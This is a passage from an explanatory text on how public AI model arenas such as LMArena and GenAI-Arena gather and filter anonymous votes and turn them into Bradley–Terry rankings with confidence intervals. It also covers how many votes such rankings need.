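Voters may choose an answer because they know it comes from a famous company. Arena therefore counts only votes cast while the model names are hidden. This excludes votes from its Side by Side mode, where users pick the two models themselves. Its Direct mode is a chat with one chosen model and normally has no voting. GenAI-Arena also keeps its anonymous battles separate from a section where visitors know which models they are comparing.

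Hiding the names on the page is not enough, because a visitor can ask a chatbot who made it. Chatbot Arena at first searched conversations for the names of models and companies, such as "GPT" or "Anthropic", and Chiang and colleagues removed any conversation that contained one. This search is simple and takes little computation, but it can also remove conversations that don't reveal a model's identity, such as a question about Claude Monet, whose first name is also the name of a model.

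In July 2025 LMArena strengthened these checks with an AI model that classifies the user's intention. It labels a conversation as an identity leak if the user directly tries to find out which model is answering, for example by asking its name. The site then removes that conversation and associated ones. Fewer than 4% of votes had the label, according to LMArena.

FlagEval-Arena detects and blocks answers that reveal a model's identity, and leaves them out of the ranking. It also hides the reasoning steps of reasoning models until after the vote, so that users compare only the final answers.

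These checks catch a name or a request for one, but a regular user can still recognise a model by patterns in its output, such as a frequent opening phrase or the usual colouring of its pictures.

### Who may vote on an output

In most arenas, only the person who wrote the prompt votes on the result. The exception was LMArena's video arena, which ran on Discord, a chat service with shared channels, so other members could also see the prompt and both clips and vote. LMArena revealed the models' names after two votes and counted only the votes cast before then towards the leaderboard, as it explained when it published the first video rankings in August 2025.

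Clips are expensive to generate, but if a second person votes on the same pair, the site can collect two opinions for the cost of one battle. The second voter also doesn't have to wait for the models. But we learn less about the models from two votes on the same pair of clips than from votes on two different pairs, because if one model happened to produce an unusually poor clip, both voters would see it.

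The person who wrote a prompt also knows better than an onlooker what it was meant to produce. If someone asks for "my grandmother's kitchen in the 1970s", an onlooker can judge whether the clip shows a plausible kitchen, but only the writer can say whether it has the right feel. LMArena therefore published a second ranking that used only people's votes on their own prompts. An onlooker may still better judge faults that don't depend on the writer's intention, such as a hand that passes through a table.

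The video arena moved from Discord to the main website in January 2026. Arena said Discord had limited who could take part, and it expected the website to bring in more languages and kinds of prompt. From then on, only the person who wrote a prompt could vote on its clips. In March, Arena dropped the separate ranking based on prompt writers' votes, because all new votes came from them.

The move did not reduce the supply of votes. According to Arena, the text-to-video leaderboard had 105,821 votes on 10 December 2025, when Arena still directed voters to Discord, and 246,783 on 6 March 2026. It gained about 141,000 votes in those three months, more than in all the time before. The wider audience probably more than made up for the lost onlookers, although the number of models also grew and the site changed its filters during this time.

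### Battles inside ordinary chats

Visitors who open Battle Mode have chosen to compare models, but many people come to Arena to use one particular model. Until 2026, their chats did not affect the rankings. Arena then began an experiment called Battles in Direct, in which a user chatting with a chosen model at some point sees two anonymous answers instead of one. After voting, the user returns to the ordinary chat (Arena, 2026).

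Since March 2026, the site has turned 10% of direct chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Votes from these battles have counted towards the leaderboards since 12 May, and Arena said it would gradually add those from March to May. The change considerably increased the number of daily votes. It also brought in longer and harder prompts, more of them about programming, because people in a direct chat are often in the middle of work.

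Users who find both answers equally good, or equally useless, can skip the vote. The site ignores skipped battles, so every counted vote is a clear choice for one answer. This makes the data simpler but loses information, because the ranking doesn't reflect how often users found the answers equal.

Arena found two biases in the new votes. The first favours the model on the left. Arena does not give a cause, but some users may choose the first answer they read so they can get on with their work. If the site assigns sides at random, this bias helps every model about equally often, so it makes votes less informative without favouring any company.

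The second bias favours models from the organisation whose model wrote the earlier replies in the chat. The user chose that model to begin with and may like how the organisation's models write, or an answer in a familiar style may fit better with the earlier replies.

Random placement would not cancel this second bias, because some companies' models are much more popular in direct chats than others. Suppose 40% of direct chats use one company's models and 2% use another's. When the first company's models appear in one of these battles, they have the advantage about 40% of the time, compared with about 2% for the second company's. Without a correction, a company's existing popularity would raise its models' scores.

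Arena corrects for both biases in its text, vision, search and document rankings by adding a term for each to the statistical model that turns votes into scores. This lets the site use these votes without treating them as ordinary ones. But the correction removes an average effect, so it would not fully correct the votes if one company's users were much more loyal than another's.

Battles have since appeared in Agent Mode, the part of the site for long tasks with tools. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), on 21 October 2026 the site began showing users of this mode two images to choose between when a task called for an image. Five days later it began counting these votes in its image rankings, where readers can also view them separately.

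### From submitted votes to counted votes

Even an anonymous, sincere vote may not count, for example because too many people sent the same prompt. If thousands of people send the same greeting or popular riddle, the ranking partly measures which model answers that one message best. In July 2025 LMArena strengthened its de-duplication, the removal of repeated prompts. It counts how often each prompt occurs, treats the most frequent 0.5% as over-represented, and keeps only a limited number of battles for each of these. This removed the tenth of submitted votes mentioned earlier.

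The filter compares prompts by a hash, a short code calculated from the text. Identical texts have the same hash, but changing a single character normally changes it. The filter is therefore good at finding copied and pasted prompts, but would probably miss a reworded version. GenAI-Museum, by contrast, deliberately shows the same prompts many times so that it can compare all its models on them.

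In January 2026, Arena extended its removal of repeated prompts to text-to-image and video battles, and began to apply its other filters, including the one for identity leaks, more consistently to all votes. Arena reported that the rankings changed very little, but warned of larger shifts in score for models and leaderboards with few votes. Other filters remove votes from users with suspicious voting patterns, and the rare battles in which a model faced itself because the site was running it through two services at once.

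Some prompts ask for something the available models can't produce. When Google's image model "nano-banana" became popular in the summer of 2025, LMArena found people asking for pictures in its vision arena, where models could answer questions about images but not create them. The site began filtering out these requests in September and did the same in its text arena a few days later.

Arena added a similar filter to its text-to-image arena in February 2026. An AI model identifies prompts that don't clearly ask for a picture, and the filter removed about 15% of prompts. Arena's examples include a request for a one-page résumé as text, a description of a moving camera shot that belongs in the video arena, and a joke about cryptocurrency with no request.

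After the filtering, strong models' scores rose and weak models' scores fell. Arena attributes this to votes on the removed prompts being close to random, which made the models look more alike. Suppose a strong model wins 80% of its battles against a weak one when the prompt is suitable and 50% when it is not. If 15% of the battles have unsuitable prompts, the strong model wins 75.5% overall, and removing those battles raises this to 80%. The wider gap fits Arena's explanation but does not confirm that the filter removed only noise. The gap would also have widened if some of the removed prompts were vague but genuine requests that weaker models handled relatively well.

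## How votes become a ranking

Ranking models by how often they win is the simplest method, but it is misleading when models face different opponents. Suppose X and Y are equally good, and each wins 75% of its battles against a weak model and 25% against a strong one. If X meets the weak model 80 times and the strong one 20 times, it wins 65 of its 100 battles. If Y meets them in the reverse proportion, it wins 35.

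Real pairings can be even more uneven. In the battle counts that Chiang and colleagues published for twelve models, GPT-4 Turbo had 3,053 battles with Claude 2.1 but only 106 with Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of Chatbot Arena, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out that a fair average would also require every model to play every other. A better method has to account for each opponent's strength, which it can estimate only from the same votes.

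### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which LMSYS borrowed from chess, gives each model a rating R. The difference between two ratings determines the predicted chance that model i beats model j:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64%, a lead of 200 points to 76%, and a lead of 400 points to 91%, or odds of 10 to 1.

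After each battle, the system adjusts both ratings according to how surprising the result was:

new Ri = Ri + K × (S − E)

S is the result for model i (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss), E is its predicted chance of winning, and K sets the size of the adjustments. If K is 32, a model with a 91% chance of winning gains about 3 points if it wins and drops about 29 if it loses. Its opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

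The final ratings depend on the order of the battles. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, A wins their first battle, and B wins their second. The first result moves A to 1016 and B to 984. B then has a predicted 45% chance of winning the second battle, so it gains 17.5 points when it wins and finishes at 1001.5 to A's 998.5. If B had won first and A second, A would have finished three points ahead.

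Elo gives recent results extra weight. This makes some sense in chess, where players improve and decline, so recent games are better evidence of their current strength. A particular version of an AI model normally stays the same, so there is no reason for its latest battle to matter more than an earlier one. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) notes that this weighting makes Elo rankings unstable. Chatbot Arena and GenAI-Arena both switched to a method that ignores the order of battles, though they kept the Elo scale. GenAI-Arena's leaderboard still uses "Elo" as the heading for its scores.

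### The Bradley–Terry model

The new method dates back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. It gives each competitor i a single positive strength γi, and the chance of winning is that competitor's share of the combined strength:

P(i beats j) = γi / (γi + γj)

Under Bradley–Terry, a model with strength γ = 3 should beat a model with γ = 1 three times out of four. Elo gives the same win rate if we define a model's score as 400 × log₁₀ γ plus a constant. Elo adjusts the scores after each battle, while Bradley–Terry is fitted to all the votes at once.

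The fitting method is maximum likelihood. For any proposed set of strengths, a computer can calculate how probable the actual votes would have been, and it searches for the set that makes them most probable. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 battles. If A's chance of winning is p, the logarithm of the probability of these results is

64 × log p + 36 × log(1 − p)

This is highest when p is 0.64, which puts A 100 points ahead. With more models, the computer adjusts all the strengths together until each model's predicted wins match its actual wins. A model that mostly faces weak opponents therefore needs many wins to get a high score. In the opening example, the method gives X and Y the same score, 191 points above the weak model and 191 below the strong one, even though X and Y were never compared directly.

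This calculation is a form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting an outcome with two possible values. Each battle becomes a row in a table with one column per model. The row has a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and 0 for the others, and the outcome is whether the left model won. The regression estimates a coefficient for each column, which is the logarithm of that model's strength. GenAI-Arena can therefore compute its ranking with ordinary statistical software.

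Adding 50 points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so organisers have to choose a reference point for the scale. Chatbot Arena did this by giving the model Mixtral 8x7B a score of 1,114, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025). A score is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores in the same arena, and we can't compare a score of 1,100 in one arena with 1,100 in another.

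### Ties, uneven pairings and known biases

The basic Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, so Jiang and colleagues count every vote twice. A clear preference becomes two wins for the preferred model, and a tie becomes one win for each. Chatbot Arena's weights have the same effect. If model A wins 50 battles against model B, loses 20 and ties 30, it gets the equivalent of 65 wins and 35 losses, which puts it 108 points ahead. Leaving out the ties would increase its lead to 159 points.

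Splitting ties in this way treats them as evidence that two models are equally strong. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions what a draw means. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will probably both get it right, and a tie will bring their scores closer even though the question was too easy to separate them. Some versions of the statistical model, such as those of Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970), predict ties directly.

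Uneven pairings can also bias the scores, but only because the Bradley–Terry formula is an approximation. Without a correction, the scores would fit best for the pairs with the most votes. Chiang and colleagues therefore divide the weight of each vote by the probability that the site would choose that pair, so that every pair has about the same total influence.

Based on the battle counts above, a vote between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 7B would count about 29 times as much as one between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. The extra weight also magnifies the effect of chance in the smaller group of votes. When LMArena introduced an improved weighting scheme in July 2025, the uncertainty in its scores grew and more models tied, according to Arena's changelog.

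This weighting can correct for a pair that met rarely, but it can't supply results for a pair that never met, or show how a retired model would have done on this year's prompts. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* therefore goes too far in saying that the weighting keeps scores unbiased no matter how the site chooses its pairs.

Organisers can correct for known biases by adding columns to the regression. Arena does this for the two biases it found in battles inside ordinary chats. For these battles, the calculation is in effect

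log-odds that the left model wins = u_left − u_right + b + c × (s_left − s_right)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and u is the logarithm of a model's strength. The term b is the advantage of being on the left. The term s is 1 for a model from the same organisation as the earlier replies and 0 for any other, and c is the advantage of coming from that organisation. If b were 0.1, the left-hand model would win 52.5% of battles between two equally strong models, neither of them from that organisation. The regression estimates b and c along with the strengths, but the ranking uses only the strengths.

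*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that sports statisticians use the same method to account for home advantage. Because a team plays both at home and away, the effect of the venue can be separated from the team's strength. An AI model similarly appears sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, so the effect of its position can be separated too. But if a model ended every answer with a joke, no one could tell from the votes alone how much of its score came from the jokes. Arena also adds style-control terms to adjust for the length and formatting of answers.

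### Confidence intervals

A different set of visitors would have produced slightly different scores. Arenas show this uncertainty as a confidence interval around each score, usually at the 95% level. If we repeated the process many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true score.

The bootstrap is one way to calculate an interval. From a set of 10,000 votes, the computer draws 10,000 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some votes appear several times and others not at all. It then recalculates the scores from this sample. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of a model's scores gives its interval.

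The "sandwich" method uses a formula instead. Its name comes from the way one matrix appears on both sides of another:

uncertainty = H⁻¹ V H⁻¹

H describes how quickly the fit gets worse as the scores move away from their best values, and V describes how much individual votes differ in the direction they push the scores. If the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right, H and V are equal and the expression reduces to H⁻¹. If the formula is wrong, the sandwich estimator still correctly measures the uncertainty in the best-fitting scores, but it does not make predictions for particular pairs more accurate.

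Chiang and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation and chose the sandwich because its intervals were smaller in large samples. But according to Arena's changelog, the leaderboard used the bootstrap until July 2025, when LMArena replaced it with a formula that gave nearly the same intervals with far less computation.

Jiang and colleagues also say they use sandwich errors, but they describe a form of resampling. They calculate the scores in 100 rounds and take the lowest and highest as the ends of the interval. With ordinary resampling, the range of 100 results would cover about 98% of the possible scores, so the intervals labelled 95% in their table may be a little too wide.

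LMArena has published its ranking code as an open-source package, Arena-Rank. It includes the weighting, the formula for the intervals and the extra terms for style, and it runs more than 30 times faster than the earlier public code, which the company had stopped maintaining. Anyone can use it to rank models from LMArena's public votes, or to rank sports teams. The package's documentation shows the top ten models from one public set of votes. The table below gives five of them, and the last column is calculated from the intervals of all ten.

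| Place by score | Model | Score | 95% interval | Possible ranks among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124.1 | 1117.6 to 1130.5 | 1 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1097.9 | 1082.0 to 1113.8 | 2 to 6 |
| 3 | Grok 4 | 1093.3 | 1078.4 to 1108.3 | 2 to 8 |
| 4 | o3 | 1079.4 | 1072.9 to 1085.9 | 2 to 9 |
| 7 | DeepSeek R1, May version | 1074.5 | 1067.2 to 1081.8 | 3 to 10 |

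The package gives a variance of 10.85 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. The square root of that is the standard error, 3.3 points, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.5 points, on either side of the score.

### From intervals to ranks

Chatbot Arena used these intervals to calculate each model's approximate rank, which is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. In the table, only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval lies entirely above o3's, so o3 has an approximate rank of 2 despite having the fourth-highest score. Several models can share a rank under this rule.

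The rule resolves uncertainty in each model's favor. Chiang and colleagues show that a model's approximate rank is very unlikely to be worse than its true rank if all the intervals contain the true scores. Ordinary 95% intervals don't ensure this. On a leaderboard with 427 models, we would expect about 21 intervals to miss the true score. The guarantee therefore requires wider intervals, which leave more models tied.

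Arena now gives each model a unique rank by score and shows the uncertainty separately as a "rank spread". The best rank in the spread is the old approximate rank. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose confidence intervals extend above the lower end of the model's own. This is clearer than a single rank because it shows that o3 came fourth but could plausibly be as high as second or as low as ninth.

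Arena also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this can be misleading. Gemini's March preview and DeepSeek R1 have overlapping spreads, 2 to 6 and 3 to 10, although the preview's whole score interval lies just above DeepSeek's. The votes can sometimes separate two models even when their score intervals overlap, as with the preview and o3. The preview leads o3 by 18.5 points. If the errors in their scores are independent, the standard error of the lead is about 8.8 points, so the lead is just large enough to pass the usual 95% test.

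### A surprising result in GenAI-Arena

Playground V2.5 led GenAI-Arena's image ranking in October 2024 with 1122 points, while PixArt-σ had 1019. A lead of 103 points means Playground should win about 64% of battles between the two, but it won 58%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that scores can be biased when a model has more "easy games" against weak opponents than "harder games" against strong ones.

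The Bradley–Terry model already adjusts for each opponent's strength, so an uneven schedule alone would not explain the gap. Playground's score would be too high only if it beat the weak models more often than the formula predicts. That is possible, since GenAI-Arena's published method does not weight the pairs equally.

But chance is enough to explain the result. Playground had about 50 battles against most of its opponents. With a 64% chance of winning each one, the standard error of its share of wins is

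√(0.64 × 0.36 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points, slightly more than the gap of 6. A model with a 64% chance would win 29 or fewer of 50 battles about one time in five. The prediction is also uncertain, because the intervals for the two scores are about 20 points wide on each side. Taking both into account, the predicted share could be anywhere from about 60% to 68%.

Even if the formula were perfect, we would expect the results for about a third of the site's 120 pairs of image models to differ from the predictions by more than one standard error. Jiang and colleagues say that reliable scores need many votes, and this result illustrates that point better than a bias from easy opponents.

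### When the assumptions fail

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single strength score per model is enough to predict the results of all its battles. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) shows that this assumption fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against the same other models imply only 60.3%. This gap is smaller than Playground's, but chance is not a plausible explanation because the large number of votes reduces the standard error to about half a percentage point. In rating points, the larger model's lead is 105 based on direct battles and 73 based on shared opponents. The direct lead may be larger because the two models write in a similar style, so voters pay more attention to the quality of the answers.

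A model's strength can also vary with the task. Singh and colleagues simulated four models with different win rates on two kinds of task. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first kind but only 20% on the second. Over 2,000 battles, the simulation gradually moved from the first task to the second. When D left halfway through, B kept the benefit of its early wins and never faced D on the task where D was stronger. The final ranking differed from the one in which all four models stayed. The researchers chose these win rates, so the simulation shows that removing models can distort a ranking, but not how much it has distorted Chatbot Arena's.

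The formula also assumes transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it predicts that A will beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. Votes can break this rule. Suppose a third of voters care most about accuracy and prefer A to B to C, another third want short answers and prefer B to C to A, and the rest like a friendly tone and prefer C to A to B. A then beats B with two thirds of the votes, B beats C by the same margin, and so does C against A. Every voter is consistent, but no single ranking fits the results. With equal numbers of battles between each pair, the Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same score and predict a 50% chance for every pair.

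*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies cycles like this in the choices of AI models that act as judges. These cycles are a particular problem when researchers compare every model with a single baseline. In the example above, C would look best with A as the baseline, and A would look best with B as the baseline. To address this, the study compares every model with every other and then applies the Bradley–Terry model. The ranking then no longer depends on a baseline, but the scores still don't show the cycle.

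The comparisons also have to connect all the models. If one group of models never meets another, the votes can't be used to compare the two groups. Even if every model meets every other, a model that wins all its battles has an infinite best-fitting strength. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that finite, unique scores exist only if, however we divide the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Organisers can force finite scores by adding a penalty for extreme ones, but the penalty would then determine the distance between two unconnected groups.

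Singh and colleagues tested how restricting which models are compared affects a ranking, using seven simulated models of known strength. The ranking was correct when any two models could be compared, but it put four of the seven in the wrong places when the pairings were restricted. They argue that removing many models could break up Chatbot Arena's comparisons in a similar way, though the simulation does not show that this has happened.

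The votes and scores that enter the ranking must be a fair sample. Suppose a provider tests ten identical copies of a model, each with a standard error of 10 points, and publishes only the highest score. On average, that score will be about 15 points too high, even if every voter is honest. The usual confidence interval does not reveal the problem, because it is calculated as if the published score were the only one. New votes after publication would gradually reduce the error.

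### Alternatives to a single strength

The Bradley–Terry model describes the win rates of roughly 91,000 pairs of models on Arena's text leaderboard with 426 differences in strength, one fewer than the number of models. This is a large simplification, because each pair could have its own win rate. Some researchers have tried to relax it while keeping the ranking. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli et al.) allows for relationships between competitors and uses them to group models into performance tiers. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) lets each model's strength vary with the prompt, then ranks models by their average strength. It can also handle more than two voting options and correct for the position of the answers.

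Another approach is to divide voters into groups and give the models a separate set of strengths for each group. This would suit a case where some voters want accuracy, others brevity and others a friendly tone. But Fang and colleagues warn that such mixtures are hard to estimate, partly because different combinations of groups and strengths can predict the same results.

Organisers could also return to win rates but give every opponent equal weight. Jiang and colleagues publish these averages alongside their scores, and none of their leading models wins more than 80%. This method needs no formula for strength and would have treated X and Y fairly in the opening example, but it needs enough votes for every pair of models. Arena's 9.2 million text votes would provide only about 100 per pair even if spread evenly, and many older models left the site before the newer ones arrived.

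## How many votes a ranking needs

The closer two models are, the more votes it takes to tell them apart. About 30 votes are usually enough if one model wins four battles out of five, while two models five rating points apart need around 50,000.

### From votes to points

Suppose two evenly matched models meet in n battles and every visitor picks a winner. The first model's share of wins will be close to 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), or 0.5/√n. On the Elo scale, a share of wins p corresponds to a gap of

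gap = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Near p = 0.5, the slope of this curve is about 695, so each extra percentage point of wins adds about 7 points to the gap. The standard error of the gap is therefore

695 × 0.5/√n ≈ 347/√n points

With 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points and the 95% interval is about ±22 points. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points takes about 4,600 votes. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving the margin takes four times as many.

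A margin of ±10 does not reliably detect a lead of 10, however. If the true lead is 10 points, the measured lead will fall short of 10 about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the votes needed to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 95% level:

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

δ is the amount by which the better model's true share of wins exceeds one half. For a model that wins 56% of the time, δ is 0.06 and n is about 731. The table gives n for other values of δ.

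| True gap in points | Better model's share of wins | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 130 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 3,200 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 12,700 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 50,800 |

Many comparisons need few votes by this standard. Lee examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes in data from Chatbot Arena. In half of them, one model won at least 82% of the votes, a difference that can normally be detected with 26 votes. But in 17.6% of the pairs, the better model won no more than 60%, and detecting a difference that small takes at least 263 votes and often far more. Such close pairs made up 14.2% of the comparisons in Pick-a-Pic, a collection of preferences between generated images, and 41% in BigCodeArena, where users can run the programs they compare. Neighbours on a leaderboard are usually close pairs, so the order at the top is among the hardest results to establish.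 Lee also warns against treating an inconclusive result as evidence that two models are equally good, since there may have been too few votes.

These formulas assume that the votes are independent. If each visitor cast ten votes on the same pair of models, and any two votes by the same visitor had a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 votes would give only about as much precision as 530 independent ones. The formulas also cover only chance error. If most voters have the same bias, more votes will measure the biased result more precisely.

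### The margins in GenAI-Arena and Chatbot Arena

In an arena, a model's score depends on its battles against all its opponents. If those opponents are about as strong as the model and their own scores are known precisely, the standard error of the model's score is again about 347/√N, where N is its total number of battles. Each battle involves two models, so the average N is twice the number of votes divided by the number of models. For Chatbot Arena, the table uses the average that Chiang and colleagues report.

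| Leaderboard | Votes | Average battles per model | Rough 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Arena, image editing, October 2024 | 1,154 | 256 | ±43 |
| GenAI-Arena, video, October 2024 | 2,024 | 405 | ±34 |
| GenAI-Arena, images, October 2024 | 6,300 | 788 | ±24 |
| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | 240,000 | 8,000 | ±8 |
| Arena, text-to-video, May 2026 | 420,893 | 21,600 | ±5 |
| Arena, text, November 2026 | 9,241,799 | 43,300 | ±3 |
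| Arena, text-to-image, January 2026 | 4,269,684 | 203,000 | ±1.5 |

First place in GenAI-Arena's image ranking was undecided. Playground V2.5 had 1122 points (+19/−20) and FLUX.1-dev had 1114 (+45/−42). The lead of 8 points is about a third of its standard error. Confirming a lead that small would take about 20,000 decisive votes between the two models, more than twice as many as the site collected for all three tasks in roughly its first seven months. Under Arena's current rule for rank spreads, Playground could have been anywhere from first to third among the ten models in the published table, and FLUX.1-dev from first to sixth. FLUX.1-dev was one of the newer models on the site, and its interval is more than twice as wide as Playground's, which suggests it had about a fifth as many votes.

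The video ranking had the same problem. CogVideoX-2B was second with 1106 points, but its interval of ±71 was wide enough to place it anywhere from first to fifth. Even so, about 2,000 votes were enough to sort the ten video models into three groups. The intervals of the top five were all above that of LaVie, in sixth place, which was above those of the bottom four. A developer could have used the ranking to rule out the bottom four models, but not to pick the best of the top five.

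The published intervals for image editing, mostly 23 to 35 points on each side, are narrower than the rule of thumb predicts. Counting ties as half a win explains some of the difference. If Jiang and colleagues also resampled the votes after duplicating them to handle ties, 1,154 votes would have counted as 2,308, making the intervals too narrow by a factor of √2. This narrowing would more than offset the slight widening from taking the most extreme of 100 results.

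Chatbot Arena had far more votes per model, but they were unevenly spread. Among the twelve models for which Chiang and colleagues published battle counts, some pairs had met only 30 times. Thirty votes alone would give a margin of ±124 points, so the scores for such pairs depend heavily on battles with other opponents. With 213,576 votes, Chiang and colleagues could place GPT-4 Turbo first and an older GPT-4 second, but Mistral Medium could have been anywhere from third to eighth, and Vicuna-33B from seventh to 25th.

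Averages hide similar differences between models on the later leaderboards. The rule of thumb gives a margin of less than one point for the Google image model, which has 717,212 votes, and about 13 points for the Z.ai image model, which has 2,929.

### Why votes run short again

A large vote total does not help rank a newly added model. Arena's changelog lists 13 additions to the text leaderboard in September 2026 alone, and each needs about 4,600 battles to reach a margin of ±10. Chatbot Arena was receiving 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day in early 2024, so a new model would have needed at least two days to reach that margin, even if it had appeared in every battle. Arena now receives many more votes, including from battles inside ordinary chats, but it also has many more models to test.

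A model that already has a score sometimes needs new votes. When a model that Arena tested anonymously is released, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Leaving out old votes can make a score more relevant to the current model, but it widens the margin of error because fewer votes remain.

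Dividing the votes by subject also widens the margins. Arena's Expert category, for the hardest and most specialised requests, contains 5.5% of text prompts. A model with 43,300 battles overall would have about 2,400 there, and its margin would grow from ±3 to ±14. Arena reports that expert prompts produce larger gaps between models, which partly makes up for having fewer votes, but the gaps would have to be more than four times as large to make up for it fully.

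Video has fewer votes to divide because clips are slow and expensive to generate. A category with 5.5% of Arena's text-to-video votes would have had about 1,200 battles per model in May 2026, giving a margin of about ±20. This is close to GenAI-Arena's margin for images, even though Arena had more than 200 times as many video votes as GenAI-Arena.

Small specialist arenas start with too few votes to rank models precisely. *SlopBench* (2026) includes an arena where visitors choose which output reads more like repetitive AI writing. Its 18 models had between 142 and 181 battles each, which gives margins of error of more than 50 points, and the study treats the results as exploratory. The arena also uses Elo updates with K = 32, so the scores would keep fluctuating no matter how many votes it collected.

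Even a large public dataset can have too few votes for studying individual pairs of models. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses 135,634 votes that LMArena released for 53 models. That averages fewer than 100 votes per pair, so the study keeps only 16 models to ensure enough votes for each pair.

### Choosing which models meet

Organisers can save votes by choosing pairs carefully. Jiang and colleagues planned to replace GenAI-Arena's random pairing with a system that favours models with fewer votes. Chiang and colleagues developed a method called active sampling, which chooses pairs according to how much one more vote would narrow their confidence interval. The chance of choosing a pair is proportional to

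√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and v describes how much its results vary. If v is the same for two pairs, one with 10 votes and the other with 1,000, the site is more than 900 times as likely to choose the first.

Chiang and colleagues compared random pairing with active sampling on simulated votes based on Chatbot Arena's scores. To estimate every pair's win rate to a set precision, random pairing needed 6,800 votes and active sampling needed 4,400, about a third fewer. To estimate the models' scores to a set precision, random pairing needed 17,200 and active sampling needed 16,400, only about 5% fewer. One likely reason is that a model's score combines its results against many opponents, so a poorly measured pair affects it less. Active sampling therefore helps most when readers want to compare two particular models, but the leaderboard mainly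 shows scores.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tried choosing battles to narrow one model's interval. On average this worked better than a version of active sampling, but twelve added battles narrowed the interval by less than 1% on every dataset. The researchers also assigned the wins according to the existing ranking instead of collecting new votes.

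A provider testing whether a new version of its model beats the old one may need fewer votes if it compares the two directly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* finds that votes between versions of the same model are 1.37 times as decisive as their scores predict. A gap 1.37 times as large takes about half as many votes to detect, because the number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap (1/1.37² ≈ 0.53).

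Choosing the prompts can help too, but less often. Lee proves that if all types of prompt separate two models about equally well, no way of dividing the votes among them does substantially better than following their natural proportions. If only a few types reveal the difference, organisers can find them with a short trial and use the remaining votes on them. The result would then describe how the models compare on those prompts, which may not be the ones users care about most.

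### Ranking four outputs at once

An arena can also collect more information from each visit by showing more than two outputs. People can compare several pictures at a glance, whereas reading several long answers takes time. *K-Sort Arena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an image and video arena that shows four outputs and lets the visitor rank them or just pick the best. The site ranks models by μ − 3σ, where μ is a model's estimated strength and σ is the uncertainty in that estimate. A new model starts low because its σ is large, then rises as votes reduce σ, even if μ stays the same.

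In a simulation with 50 models, K-Sort Arena found the correct order after 716 four-way comparisons. Elo with random pairing needed 11,692 two-way comparisons, 16.3 times as many. Comparing four outputs instead of two made the ranking converge only about twice as fast. Much of the advantage comes from how the site updates its estimates and chooses which models to compare, and an arena that compares two outputs at a time could adopt the same methods.

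The comparison with Elo also makes the new method look better than it should, because Chatbot Arena and GenAI-Arena had already replaced Elo with the Bradley–Terry model. In the simulation, Elo's scores kept oscillating after thousands of comparisons. A fairer test would have fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the same two-way votes.

The simulated voters were also unrealistically consistent. In one version the better model always won, and in another the result contradicted the true order 5% of the time, however close the models were. In a real arena, a model with a 10-point lead loses almost half its battles against the weaker model. Li, Liu and colleagues report that about 30 comparisons were enough to place a new model among the existing 50. Each comparison included four outputs, so 30 comparisons would give 90 paired results for the new model. Even 90 independent votes would leave a margin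 of about ±72 points.

A four-way ranking also takes more effort than a single vote. Each ranking contains six pairs, so 716 rankings produce 4,296 paired results, and Elo needed only 2.7 times that number. Ranking four outputs takes four clicks, so the advantage over Elo is about fourfold when measured in clicks.

The six pairs are also not six independent votes, although Li, Liu and colleagues assume that their benefits add up. All six come from one visitor and one prompt, and each output appears in three of them. If a usually good model draws a hand with seven fingers, it may lose three pairs because of one bad picture. The pairs also can't contradict each other, because four outputs can be ranked in only 24 orders, while six separate votes can come out in 64 ways. Treating the pairs as independent would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

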